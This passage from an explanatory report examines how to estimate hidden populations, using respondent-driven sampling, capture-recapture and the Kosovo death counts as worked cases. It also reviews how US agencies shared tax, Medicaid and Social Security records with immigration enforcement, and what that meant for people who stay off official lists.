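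KCRHA also raised its 2024 count of homeless people, in and out of shelters, from 16,385 to 16,868. According to The Center Square's *King County's homeless count revised up to 16,868*, the agency had added a group of people sleeping outside while still processing the data. It later took down its detailed report on that count to fix a technical error.

### A test against a known population

The King County estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true number. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested the method on a known population, the 2,402 male heads of household in 25 rural Ugandan villages. A medical research unit surveyed these villages every year and had data on the men's age, religion, tribe, wealth and HIV status.

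The researchers started with ten seeds and gave out three coupons at a time. They rewarded each interview or successful recruitment with soap, salt or school books worth about $1. In 54 days they recruited 927 men. The sample resembled the population in most respects, but it had too few young men and rich men.

The weights should have corrected this but generally did not. A weighted estimate was closer to the truth than the raw figure in only 31% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the estimator and sample size. For the full sample, the typical error was 6 percentage points before weighting and 7 points after. Between 50% and 74% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

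The weights failed because they correct only for differences in the number of contacts. Men over 50 were over-represented, but they knew about as many other household heads as younger men did. When the researchers instead used their full data to calculate how likely each kind of man was to join, weighting improved 87% of the estimates from the full sample, but no survey of a hidden population would have that data.

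This was a single survey, and it recruited 39% of the population, whereas the random-walk theory assumes a small sample. However, using only the first 250 recruits did not solve the problem. The villages were also a favourable setting, because the men were well connected and had no reason to hide. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat the method as a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than the alternatives.

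### People whom the coupons miss

A person who knows nobody else in the population cannot receive a coupon from one of its members. No weight can correct for this, because the weight would have to be 1/0. Researchers usually respond by starting chains in many places. KCRHA gives its first coupons to outreach workers, who distribute them in encampments around the county. One coupon can then bring in the rest of a small, separate group, but a man who camps alone in the woods will take part only if an outreach worker happens to find him.

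Living far from an interview site also keeps some people from taking part. In Uganda, the share of men recruited ranged from 10% in one village to 65% in another. McCreesh, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of the role of location and distance in recruitment*, found that men who lived more than a kilometre from a site had 43% lower odds of joining. Opening more sites, as in King County, is a sensible remedy.

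Fear can reduce recruitment almost everywhere at once. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* describes a survey in which recruitment fell after the arrest of three gay rights activists and again after further arrests. Participants returned only 455 of the survey's 1,706 coupons.

### Contacts that participants misreport

Few people can say exactly how many homeless people or sex workers they know. In the Ugandan villages, men seemed to favour multiples of five in their answers. Only 30% of recruits were contacts their recruiter had listed at his first interview.

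If everyone reports twice as many contacts as they have, the weights all halve and the estimated share stays the same. But if, in the benefit register example, the unrecorded people report 6 contacts instead of 4 and the recorded people answer correctly, the estimated share on the register rises from 33% to 43%, and the estimated population falls from 15,000 to 11,667.

Defenders of the method reply that it tolerates such errors fairly well, and Almquist and colleagues cite work showing that the standard estimator is robust to them. In Uganda, changing the definition of a contact made very little difference, but the weights performed poorly under every definition.

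### Recruitment that is not random

The theory behind respondent-driven sampling assumes that participants choose at random among their contacts and that everyone who receives a coupon comes. In *Respondent Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013) separated the recruiter's choice of contacts from the contacts' decision to come by asking recruiters whom they had offered coupons to.

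Young men were missing mainly because recruiters seldom offered them coupons. Recruiters reported offers to 18% of men in their twenties and 33% of men aged 50 or over, probably because villagers did not regard an unmarried man as the head of a household. Among men with a reported offer, 69% of the richest group joined, compared with 85% of the poorest, who may have valued the soap and salt more.

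The most important result for counting unrecorded people is that men who had skipped the research unit's last annual survey were also less likely to be recruited. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 17% of them, compared with 36% of the men who had taken part in the survey. Among men offered a coupon, 65% of those who had skipped the survey joined, compared with 82% of those who had taken part. This tendency for people missing from one source to be missing from the other is called correlation bias.

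The published counts show how badly this could affect a multiplier. If the annual survey had been the register, it would have listed 1,288 of the 2,402 men. Of the 917 men who joined the network sample through a coupon, 679 (74%) had been in the annual survey. Without weighting, the multiplier gives a total of 1,288 / 0.74, or about 1,740 men, implying about 450 unrecorded men when there were really 1,114.

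Weighting would have corrected this bias only if the men who skipped the annual survey had about 40% as many contacts as those who took part, but McCreesh and colleagues found that under-represented groups did not generally have much smaller networks. The bias may be smaller elsewhere, because here the same research unit ran both surveys, and a man who disliked one had reason to avoid the other. Even so, someone who avoids a benefit office may also be wary of an interview site run by a local authority.

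### People who come for the money

Payment attracts ineligible people to surveys. Goel and Salganik (2009) note that people who do not use drugs commonly try to join studies of people who inject them. In Uganda, 1,141 men came for an interview, but 196 were ineligible and 16 had already taken part. The researchers could identify them because they had a list of everyone eligible, which researchers surveying a hidden population do not have.

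Impostors tend to make the estimated population too large because they are unlikely to be on the register. If ten of them joined the earlier sample of 100 and each claimed 4 contacts, the estimate would rise from 15,000 to 17,500.

Researchers can make cheating harder. A survey in Zimbabwe used software to check that nobody redeemed the same coupon twice, and the one in Kampala turned away anyone who had received a coupon from a stranger. Researchers can also pay less, but then fewer people may take part. Thunnissen, Buffel and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, offered gay and bisexual men in Belgium €10 for an online survey and €5 for each person they recruited. They needed 625 participants and got 193. Community groups told them that these men already received too many requests from researchers and considered it bad manners to forward survey links.

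### How far off a single survey can be

Even a survey with none of these problems can give a result far from the truth. People tend to know others like themselves, so a recruit often adds little to what the recruiter has told the researchers. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 10, a survey of 500 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 50.

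Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, measured design effects on 85 real networks. One contained 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, from a study that focused on sex workers, people who injected drugs and their partners. The others were friendship networks at 84 American schools. The researchers simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people on each network and compared the results with the true values. They assumed ideal conditions, in which participants recruited at random, everyone invited took part and everyone reported their contacts correctly.

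On average, the estimates were almost exactly right. But estimates from individual surveys varied widely, with a median design effect of 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools. In a review of 91 earlier studies, more than half were planned for a design effect below 1.5. The usual 95% intervals were also far too narrow, and typically contained the true value only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

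These results cast doubt on King County's margins of error. If the 2022 estimate used the published shelter count, a simple random sample of 671 people would have given an interval of about 6,500 to 8,900. The published interval, 6,816 to 8,555, is narrower, even though a network sample should be less precise than a random one. With a design effect of 5, the interval would be about 5,100 to 10,300.

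The initial results for 2026 do not include margins of error. On the same assumptions, with 2,000 interviews, the margin would be about 2,400 people either way. The estimated increase since 2024 was 2,019 people, so it could be due to chance.

Almquist and colleagues accept that the variance is larger than they would like. They argue that policymakers mostly use the central estimate, so it matters most that that estimate is right on average. But a county does one survey every two years, and being right on average over thousands of hypothetical surveys is little help if this year's is off by 2,000 people.

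### Sex workers in Zimbabwe

Chabata, Fearon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Bias in Population Size Estimates Among Hidden Populations*, looked for signs of bias in estimates that combine network samples with the service multiplier. They estimated the number of female sex workers at nine small towns and truck stops in Zimbabwe. Their register listed the women who had visited a sexual health programme in the previous six months.

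At one site, the programme had seen 165 women, and a weighted 20.5% of the women in the survey said the programme had seen them. Dividing 165 by that share gave an estimate of 805 sex workers, with a 95% interval of 456 to 1,142. The lowest estimate for any site was 194, with an interval of 62 to 325.

The researchers checked whether the share of women who had visited the programme stabilised as recruitment went on. At seven of the nine sites, it was still falling when the survey stopped after five waves. This was probably because of the choice of seeds. The researchers had avoided finding seeds through the programme, but at six sites at least five of the six seeds had visited it, and their contacts were probably more likely to have visited it too.

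If the share is too high, the estimated population is too low. At one of the seven sites, 84 visitors and a share of 20.6% gave an estimate of 408 women. If the share had settled at 15%, the estimate would have been 560. A health ministry that relied on the lower figure would budget for too few women and overestimate the proportion the programme was reaching.

At five sites, chains from different seeds also led to different shares, which suggests that the women there formed groups that seldom recruited from each other. More reassuringly, women in the survey who said they had visited the programme were similar in age, education and HIV status to those in its records. But 84% of these survey participants had lived at the site for at least two years, compared with 75% of the women in the records, so the survey may have missed some women who moved around.

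Nobody knows the true number of sex workers at these sites, so the researchers could suggest the direction of the bias but not its size. They recommend using more than one register and running these checks while a survey is still open, so that it can continue if the share has not settled.

### What better estimators have fixed

The most useful progress has been in estimating margins of error. The tree bootstrap does this by creating many artificial samples from the real one. It draws seeds at random, then draws from each seed's recruits, and so on down the chains. This preserves people's tendency to recruit others like themselves. In simulations, the method's intervals contained the true value more often than those of earlier methods.

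Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020), in *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*, proved that the tree bootstrap works for large samples if every participant recruits the same number of people and that number stays below a threshold, which depends on how strongly the population divides into groups. Above the threshold, the design effect grows with the sample, so extra interviews reduce the error more slowly.

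Researchers may not be able to tell from a sample when its margin of error is wrong. The older methods assume that a recruit's chance of having a trait depends only on whether the recruiter has it. Verdery and colleagues tested this assumption on 215 school and university networks and found it false in every one. But most of the samples they simulated from those networks passed the test, so a researcher with only a sample would usually have missed the problem. They proposed two ways to calculate the variance that reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

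Another estimator, successive sampling, accounts for the fact that nobody can take part twice, which matters when a survey reaches a large share of a small population. But it needs the population's size as an input, which is what researchers use a multiplier study to estimate.

McCreesh and colleagues also tried to correct for people who received a coupon but did not come. They compared each group's share of the offers with its share of the sample, and gave more weight to groups that turned up less often than expected. This cut the error in the estimates by 38% for wealth, 29% for tribe and 19% for religion. The error for age fell by only 2%, because most of the missing young men had never been offered a coupon.

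## The case for not making help depend on a record

Governments have used records to tax, conscript and expel people as well as to help them. Some of those missing from today's records stay out because they know this, and adding them can harm them. This gives reason to doubt that people are better off being counted, which is the assumption behind both completing the records and estimating who is missing from them. People who doubt it think institutions should instead find ways to serve those who have no record.

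The political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known historical version of this argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers so that officials could tax villages they had never seen and draft their young men. He called this making a society legible. One of his examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under German occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. Scott observed that the same knowledge could in principle have been used to feed those people instead of deporting them. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he argued that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia had deliberately moved out of reach of lowland states and grew crops that were hard to tax. Some historians doubt that this was so deliberate, but people can certainly choose to stay out of records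 for their own protection.

### When a record helps and when it harms

When an allocator gives unrecorded people a weight of zero, they miss out if it is assigning clinic places but are protected if it is choosing people to investigate or deport. Allegheny County has models of both kinds, so a mother with an empty file could miss an offer of voluntary support and also avoid an investigation.

For someone deciding whether to enrol in a programme, the value of being recorded is roughly

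*p* × *b* − *q* × *c*,

where *p* is how much the record raises their chance of getting help, *b* is what the help is worth to them, *q* is how much the record raises their chance of some penalty, and *c* is what the penalty would cost them.

Suppose health cover for a child is worth $4,000 a year to a family, and a parent's deportation would be as bad for the family as losing $400,000. If enrolling guarantees the cover, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of deportation by less than one percentage point. If the parents believe the increase is two points, they expect enrolling to leave them $4,000 worse off, and they will keep the child out of the programme even if the child is a citizen. Their decision depends on their estimate of this risk, which has to cover the whole time the record exists, because a later government may use the record for something else.

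### Tax, Medicaid and housing files

After the Watergate scandal, the US Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from giving taxpayers' information to other agencies except under strict conditions. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code.

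The Copper Courier reported that a federal judge refused in May 2025 to block the sharing of immigrants' tax data. By the time a judge blocked the policy in November 2025, the IRS had shared 47,289 records. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that an appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. The administration complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, and Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". An immigrant asking whether it was safe to file a return would have got a different answer in May 2025 than in November 2025.

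Medicaid's files are larger and less well protected. In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, agreed to give ICE access to enrollees' names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other details. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) notes that the agreement did not clearly limit this access to noncitizens. CMS had previously promised applicants that it would not use their immigration status for enforcement, so the agreement changed the terms under which people had already enrolled.

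People without legal status cannot enrol in Medicaid, but many are in its files. When a hospital treats one of them in an emergency, Medicaid may pay the bill, and the state reports the payment to CMS. People who want to be sure of staying out of the files therefore have to avoid the hospital. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that sharing Medicaid data for immigration enforcement had created "a chilling effect for patients seeking vital emergency medical care", as Privacy Daily's *Federal Court Blocks HHS From Using State Medicaid Data for Immigration Enforcement* (2025) reports.

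In August 2025 a judge temporarily blocked the sharing for the 20 states that had sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that using the data for immigration enforcement threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly, and that the agencies had shown no sign of considering this. It did not find that such sharing was always unlawful. In December it let CMS share some basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, but only for people who were in the country unlawfully. That order covered 22 states, so CMS could share more data from the others.

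KFF doubted that CMS could comply. The version of the data available to researchers has no field that identifies people without legal status. The nearest category, people eligible only for emergency care, also includes lawful immigrants still in a five-year waiting period for full coverage. Medicaid had not needed to distinguish the two groups because neither qualified for full coverage.

In January 2026 CMS sent ICE data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the data to Palantir, a data analytics company, and that a judge paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted the error. CMS then sent ICE the dataset again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official said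 the agency could not be sure of finding every version. Palantir said it had deleted its copy.

Palantir makes an app for ICE called ELITE. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the app uses Medicaid data to map people whom agents might arrest and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. The Census Bureau made similar estimates to count people in the correct county, but agents can also use such estimates to find someone's home.

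In September 2026, the court was still deciding whose Medicaid data ICE could have. On 3 September, the judge ruled out access to the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). He was sceptical about access to data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who came to the country as children. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the states and the administration to agree on the scope of his order.

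Housing files can put citizens at risk too. Tucker's proposal for the Hamilton Project cites a 2025 news report that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team set up to cut federal spending, was using public housing data to find citizens who lived with undocumented people. The aim was to exclude the whole household, including the citizens.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, says it will use every lawful tool to remove people with final deportation orders. Supporters of that policy have reason to consider the harm to other people, even if they see a deportation as a gain for the public and have little sympathy for those who hide from it. The January dataset also exposed lawful residents, and a parent's fear can keep a citizen child from seeing a doctor.

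### The Social Security death file

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) listed 6,231 living immigrants as dead, according to a letter from its inspector general (SSA OIG, 2025). Other agencies and businesses use SSA's death file to decide whom to stop paying and to detect identity fraud. Acting commissioner Leland Dudek ordered the change after the Department of Homeland Security told SSA that the immigrants' parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* reports that SSA gave them false dates of death and renamed the file the "ineligible master file".

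A person whom SSA lists as dead loses any benefits, cannot work legally and may lose access to a bank account. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* cites reports that the aim of listing the immigrants as dead was to make them leave the country. It also cites a report that nearly three dozen of them went to Social Security offices, proved they were alive and got their records restored. SSA reversed the remaining entries in early June. Later that month it marked the same people's records to show that they had a Social Security number but no current immigration status.

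In June 2026 Jeremiah Schofield, a former SSA executive, alleged that DHS had sent SSA a second list in April 2025, with 2.7 million people to mark as dead. In his account, quoted by Blumenthal and Warren (2026), two senators who published his disclosure, a DOGE member said the purpose was that either these people's lives "would be ruined" and they would leave, or they would go to a Social Security office for help and end up in detention. Schofield said that, as far as he knew, SSA had not marked the people on this list by the time he left in October 2025. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that the current commissioner, Frank Bisignano, who took over after the April entries, told Congress that SSA had added no living people to the file since his arrival and had no plans to.

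Bisignano was presumably speaking of deliberate entries, because SSA also lists living people as dead by accident. SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026) reports that SSA posted about 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 were wrong. The error rate was only 0.22%, but each person wrongly listed had to rely on SSA to correct the record. If Schofield's account is right, some people on the second list would have risked arrest by asking for a correction.

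The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) reports that the agency had used DHS data to add missing citizenship information to about 25 million records and was changing the status on another 8.5 million. The agency describes the work as a way to prevent fraud and pay benefits correctly. A naturalised citizen whose file still listed her as a foreigner would benefit. But Medicaid files also contain Social Security numbers, so an agency that linked the two sets of records could more easily sort patients by citizenship.

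### How fear widens the coverage gap

KFF and *The New York Times* surveyed immigrant adults in 2025, before CMS announced in November that it planned to share Medicaid data. About half (51%) were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might pass their information to immigration authorities. Some 14% said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries. Among those who were probably undocumented, 48% said this.

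This is weaker evidence than a measured fall in enrolment or tax filing, because people who avoid care may still be enrolled. It also reflects fear of immigration enforcement in general, not only of data sharing. A court brief from advocates including the National Health Law Program, NHeLP (2025), points to an earlier case in which enrolment did fall. It cites a 2020 analysis by Randy Capps and colleagues of the "public charge" rule, which let officials count the use of some benefits against people applying for green cards. Using census data, Capps and colleagues found a steep decline in immigrant families' use of benefits. A similar decline in Medicaid would now be hard to interpret, because a 2025 law ended eligibility for many refugees and some other lawful immigrants from October 2026.

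Even a modest withdrawal would affect the people who stay enrolled. Suppose 70 of the 700 recorded residents of district B withdraw from the records. B's coverage falls from 70% to 63%, and its share of the $1,000,000 grant falls from $424,242 to $398,734. All 1,000 residents lose, including citizens who never considered withdrawing. Officials who see only the enrolment figures may conclude that B needs less help than before.

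Tax records are especially important because they were the only source for about 61% of the noncitizens of unknown legal status in the Census Bureau's experimental census. If one in ten of those people stopped filing, about 6% of the whole group would disappear from the combined records.

Capture-recapture may not reveal the loss. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 homeless adults in the earlier example become afraid and leave both the benefit file and the shelter register, while the other 800 appear on each list at the same rates as before. The lists now hold 480 and 400 people, with 240 on both. The estimated total is then 480 × 400 / 240 = 800, and the city would conclude that homelessness had fallen by a fifth.

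### Ways to help people without a record

Programmes can give the same help to everyone. If the government divides its $1,000,000 equally among all 2,000 residents of the two districts, each resident gets $500. The 110 unrecorded people in need are then paid too, but only $225,000 of the total goes to people in need. If the government pays only recorded people in need, each of them gets $2,941 and the 110 unrecorded people get nothing. Paying all 2,000 residents $2,941 each would cost about $5.9 million.

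Defenders of universal payments reply that the government can recover much of the money by taxing people who did not need it. The government would still use records, but a missing record would then mean lost tax revenue rather than a poor person going without help. Delivery is a harder problem, because a payment into a bank account still excludes people without one, and some people may collect cash twice if there is no list. Universal services avoid this problem more easily, since a school can give lunch to every child who turns up.

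Another option is to accept people's word that they are in need. Thailand did this for informal workers, though they still needed a digital identity. Suppose the government offers its 200 support places by lottery to anyone who declares a need. All 450 people in need apply, and so do 155 others, a tenth of everyone else. About 149 places go to people in need, 36 of them unrecorded. When the government used its records, all 200 places went to people in need, but none went to unrecorded people.

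Community vouching would remove some false claims. A teacher, a nurse or two neighbours could confirm that a family lives in the district and needs help, and the programme would not have to store the family's papers. However, vouching depends on the family being known and liked. In the Ugandan network survey, recruiters seldom offered coupons to young men, and a village committee might overlook newcomers in the same way. People could also demand favours for vouching.

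A smaller change is to keep the ranked list but reserve some places for people who walk in. If the government reserves 49 of its 200 places for people with no record, it can help 49 of the 110 unrecorded people in need (45%) and 151 of the 340 recorded ones (44%). To set that number, it needs only an estimate of how many unrecorded people are in need, not their names. If the estimate is too high, little is wasted, because the government can return unused places to the ranked list at the end of each month. It is harder to notice when the estimate is too low, since the people who are most afraid will not join the queue.

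Agencies can also send a case to a staff member whenever a search finds no record, instead of refusing automatically. If all 300 unrecorded residents of B applied and each case took half an hour, one caseworker would need about four weeks. The same rule would have helped the Belfast mother who lost her Child Benefit, because somebody would have asked her whether she had come home before her payments were stopped. It works only if people can safely come to the office, so immigrant-rights advocates often want a firewall, a rule that stops services from passing information to immigration officers.

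Some records can stay where enforcement agencies do not routinely see them. KFF notes that some states use their own money to provide health coverage to immigrants regardless of status, and that these states do not have to report the enrollees to CMS. States also cannot require Medicaid applicants to disclose the immigration status of relatives who are not applying. These arrangements let a clinic keep the medical history it needs. They offer less protection than having no record, because a later law or court order could give agencies access to the files.

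### Fraud, and what a missing record hides

Critics can fairly say that checking records catches fraud. HMRC's travel checks did, though they also harmed eligible families. Even the small rewards in the Ugandan survey attracted ineligible men, and a programme that gives cash to anyone who asks will probably attract many more ineligible people.

Capping the number of walk-in places limits how many can go to ineligible people. If a quarter of the people who took the 49 walk-in places were ineligible, the programme would waste about 12 of its 200 places, or 6%, and the other 37 would go to people the ranked list could never have reached. A shelter has less need for checks than a cash programme, because few people with a comfortable home will queue for a shelter bed.

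Pearce and colleagues raise a different difficulty. People who avoid ordinary services often end up in emergency care, and their health records then show the crisis but not the years of unmet need before it. The researchers argue for linking more files, and cite a Canadian study that linked the health data of 13,318 people who had overdosed on opioids to employment, welfare and police records. In the year before their first overdose, 66% had been unemployed, half had received social assistance and 39% had been in contact with the police. Each contact may have been a chance to offer help, and a programme that kept no records could not have found the pattern.

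But Pearce and colleagues also suggest linking data, with names removed, from clinics that treat sex workers in confidence. Many patients may use such a clinic because they trust it to tell no one. If even a few believed the police could trace them through the linked file, the clinic might lose the patients the researchers most want to understand. A one-off study with consent would carry less risk than a permanent link.

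### Chosen and imposed absence

Tucker anticipated the worry that her proposal would encourage surveillance. She would apply it only where a prediction makes a person better off, which excludes systems for finding people to deport. She would also exempt people who have chosen to leave no data, such as those who avoid credit cards and smartphones.

The first condition is hard to apply because a file's purpose can change. Medicaid's records made patients better off when CMS collected them, and ICE gained access to the same records years later. An auditor who used Tucker's test to approve the collection would have been right at the time. To protect people afterwards, the test would also have to cover who might later get access to the file and whether anyone could delete the copies.

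The second condition requires an agency to know why someone is absent. Imagine three women who have no Medicaid record. One dislikes giving personal data to anybody, another lives too far from an enrolment office, and the third wants cover for her citizen son but fears that applying will lead ICE to her husband. The agency can't tell them apart from its files. Even if officials knew the third woman's reasons, they might disagree about whether Tucker's exemption covers her. It seems to, because she made a conscious choice, but she made it under a threat and would enrol if the threat went away. If the agency counts her absence as chosen, it has no duty to fix the problem that keeps her son from seeing a doctor.

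The agency could ask people for their reasons, but it would first have to find them, and those most afraid would be the least likely to answer. A register of people who opted out would itself be a list of people with something to fear from records.

An agency can avoid much of this problem by offering the same help with and without a record. The woman who lives far away can register when a mobile office visits, the woman who fears for her husband can take her son to a walk-in clinic, and neither has to explain herself. But if registered families get full health cover and everyone else gets only first aid, the boy's mother still has to choose between her husband's safety and her son's health.

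## Whether people missing from every list can be counted

Officials running a programme that reserves places for people without a record need to know roughly how many such people there are. Capture-recapture can estimate the number, but only with an assumption about the people who are on none of the lists. Supporters think analysts can often defend this assumption from what they know about the lists. Critics think analysts often can't, and that officials would then be better off with no number than with a guess they could mistake for a measurement.

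### One table, many totals

In the homelessness example, 300 people were in both the benefit file and the shelter register, 300 were only in the benefit file and 200 were only in the shelter register. The estimate that another 200 were on neither list assumed that the lists were independent. The odds ratio, *θ*, measures how far that is from the truth. It is the odds that a shelter user is in the benefit file, divided by the same odds for a homeless person who does not use shelters. If *n*₀₀ is the number of people on neither list, then

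*θ* = (300 / 200) / (300 / *n*₀₀), which gives *n*₀₀ = 200 × *θ*.

| Assumed odds ratio | Odds of being in the benefit file, shelter users | Same odds, everyone else | People on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 1,400 |

Every row fits the city's three counts exactly, so the city cannot tell from them which row is right. An odds ratio of 2 or 3 is quite possible, because someone who distrusts officials may avoid both the benefit office and the shelters. The ratio could also be below 1, because claimants who can use their benefits to pay for a hostel may seldom need a shelter. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that only 100 people are missing from both lists.

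Now suppose that another 500 homeless adults have no legal residence, and that neither the benefit office nor the shelters accept them. The true total is 500 higher, but the table stays the same. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* lists "bias due to uncountable persons" separately from correlation bias. The difference matters to anyone trying to reach these people, but it can't be seen in the counts. The table is the same whether 200 people are on neither list by chance and 500 could never have been on one, or all 700 could have been listed and the odds ratio is 3.5.

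A bigger dataset does not help. If the city were ten times as large, with 3,000, 3,000 and 2,000 people in the three groups, the margin of error would be a much smaller share of the total, but the number of people on neither list could still be 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000.

The damage from a wrong assumption depends on how many people the lists miss. If an analyst assumes independence and the true odds ratio is *θ*, the error in the estimated total, as a share of the true total, is

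*p*₀ × (1/*θ* − 1),

where *p*₀ is the share of the population on neither list. This is the two-list case of a formula that Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, proved for any number of lists. With an odds ratio of 3, 43% of the homeless adults are on neither list and the estimate is 29% too low. If only 3% were on neither list, the same odds ratio would make the estimate just 2% too low. The method is therefore most dependable where the lists already cover nearly everyone.

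### Why a better fit does not settle it

The same problem exists with any number of lists. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show why by splitting the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns, into two factors:

likelihood = *L*₁(*N*, *π*₀) × *L*₂(observed shares).

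*N* is the total population and *π*₀ is the chance that a person is on no list. *L*₂ is the probability of the pattern of overlaps among the people on at least one list. In the homelessness example, 37.5% of recorded people are on both lists, 37.5% are only in the benefit file and 25% are only in the shelter register. All the information about overlaps is in *L*₂, which contains neither *N* nor *π*₀.

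With *n* recorded people, the other factor is

*L*₁ = C(*N*, *n*) × *π*₀^(*N* − *n*) × (1 − *π*₀)^*n*,

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* people from *N*. It has two unknowns and only one piece of data, the 800 people on at least one list. A city with 1,000 homeless adults whose lists miss 20% of them would have about 800 on record. So would a city with 1,600 whose lists miss half, or one with 8,000 whose lists miss 90%. Taken literally, *L*₁ is highest when *N* is 800 and nobody is missing, which is no use to anyone.

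To get from the overlaps to a total, an analyst needs an identifying assumption, a rule for calculating *π*₀ from the observed shares. With two lists, the rule is

*π*₀ / (1 − *π*₀) = *θ* × (0.375 × 0.25) / 0.375 = 0.25 × *θ*.

Setting *θ* to 1 gives a *π*₀ of 20% and a total of 1,000. Changing *θ* changes the total but not *L*₂. Two models can therefore fit the overlaps equally well but give arbitrarily different totals.

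Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues object to the common practice of fitting many models and choosing the one that fits best, because a good fit to the overlaps among recorded people doesn't show that the model also holds for people on no list. Analysts also often simplify their models to narrow the margin of error, for example by assuming that two particular lists have no link. They can at least test these simplifications against the data, but a wrong one can badly bias the total, so the researchers recommend making as few as possible.

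Some models make it hard to tell what the identifying assumption is. Latent class models treat the population as a mix of several hidden groups, with the lists independent within each group. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that the overlaps are guaranteed to determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. Analysts often allow up to ten groups, which would require 20 lists, but few studies have more than five or six. The software still produces a total, but it depends partly on the analyst's starting assumptions.

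They advise analysts to choose the identifying assumption first and justify it by how the organisations made their lists. If no assumption is defensible, they think analysts should publish no estimate from those data. This is stricter than the usual advice to try several models and publish the range of estimates, which doesn't help if all the models share one bad assumption.

### Deaths in the Kosovo war

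The researchers tried this approach on civilian deaths in Kosovo between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Four lists together contained 4,400 different deaths. Three came from interviews with refugees by the American Bar Association (1,528 deaths), Human Rights Watch (685) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (1,786). The fourth (1,910) came from exhumations for the international war crimes tribunal.

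They chose the lists of the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch because they could argue that the two were independent. Neither organisation had made an obvious effort to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to other projects, and both had interviewed people in much the same places. The two lists had 108 deaths in common, so the estimated total was 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691.

An earlier team had used Fienberg's assumption that there was no highest-order interaction among the four lists. This means that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which seems hard to judge from knowing how the interviewers worked. Applied without further simplification, the assumption gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths.

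The researchers also considered how their own assumption might fail. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely than others to reach the Bar Association too. They therefore repeated the calculation with odds ratios above 1:

| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The two lists are independent (odds ratio 1) | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
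| Odds ratio 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| Odds ratio 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| Odds ratio 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |
| No highest-order interaction among the four lists | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

Raising the first estimate to 16,941 would require an odds ratio of nearly 2 between the two lists. The researchers thought this was a lot of dependence for these lists, and took it as another reason to doubt the higher figure.

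Two studies with different data provide an outside check. One estimated 12,000 deaths, with an interval of 5,500 to 18,300, and the other estimated 8,000, with an interval of 5,800 to 10,200. Both intervals contain 9,691, but only the wider one contains 16,941, which weakly favours the estimate of 9,691.

The estimate still depends heavily on which lists are compared. The same two-list calculation for the other five pairs gives totals between about 5,500 and 7,200. If deaths on one wartime list are usually more likely than others to appear on a second, those totals are too low and the highest of the six, 9,691, is probably the best. But the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch would also have few deaths in common if they tended to reach different families, and then 9,691 would be too high. The case for independence is reasonable, but a range of about 8,000 to 15,000 describes the evidence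 better than any single number.

### Victims of modern slavery in the UK

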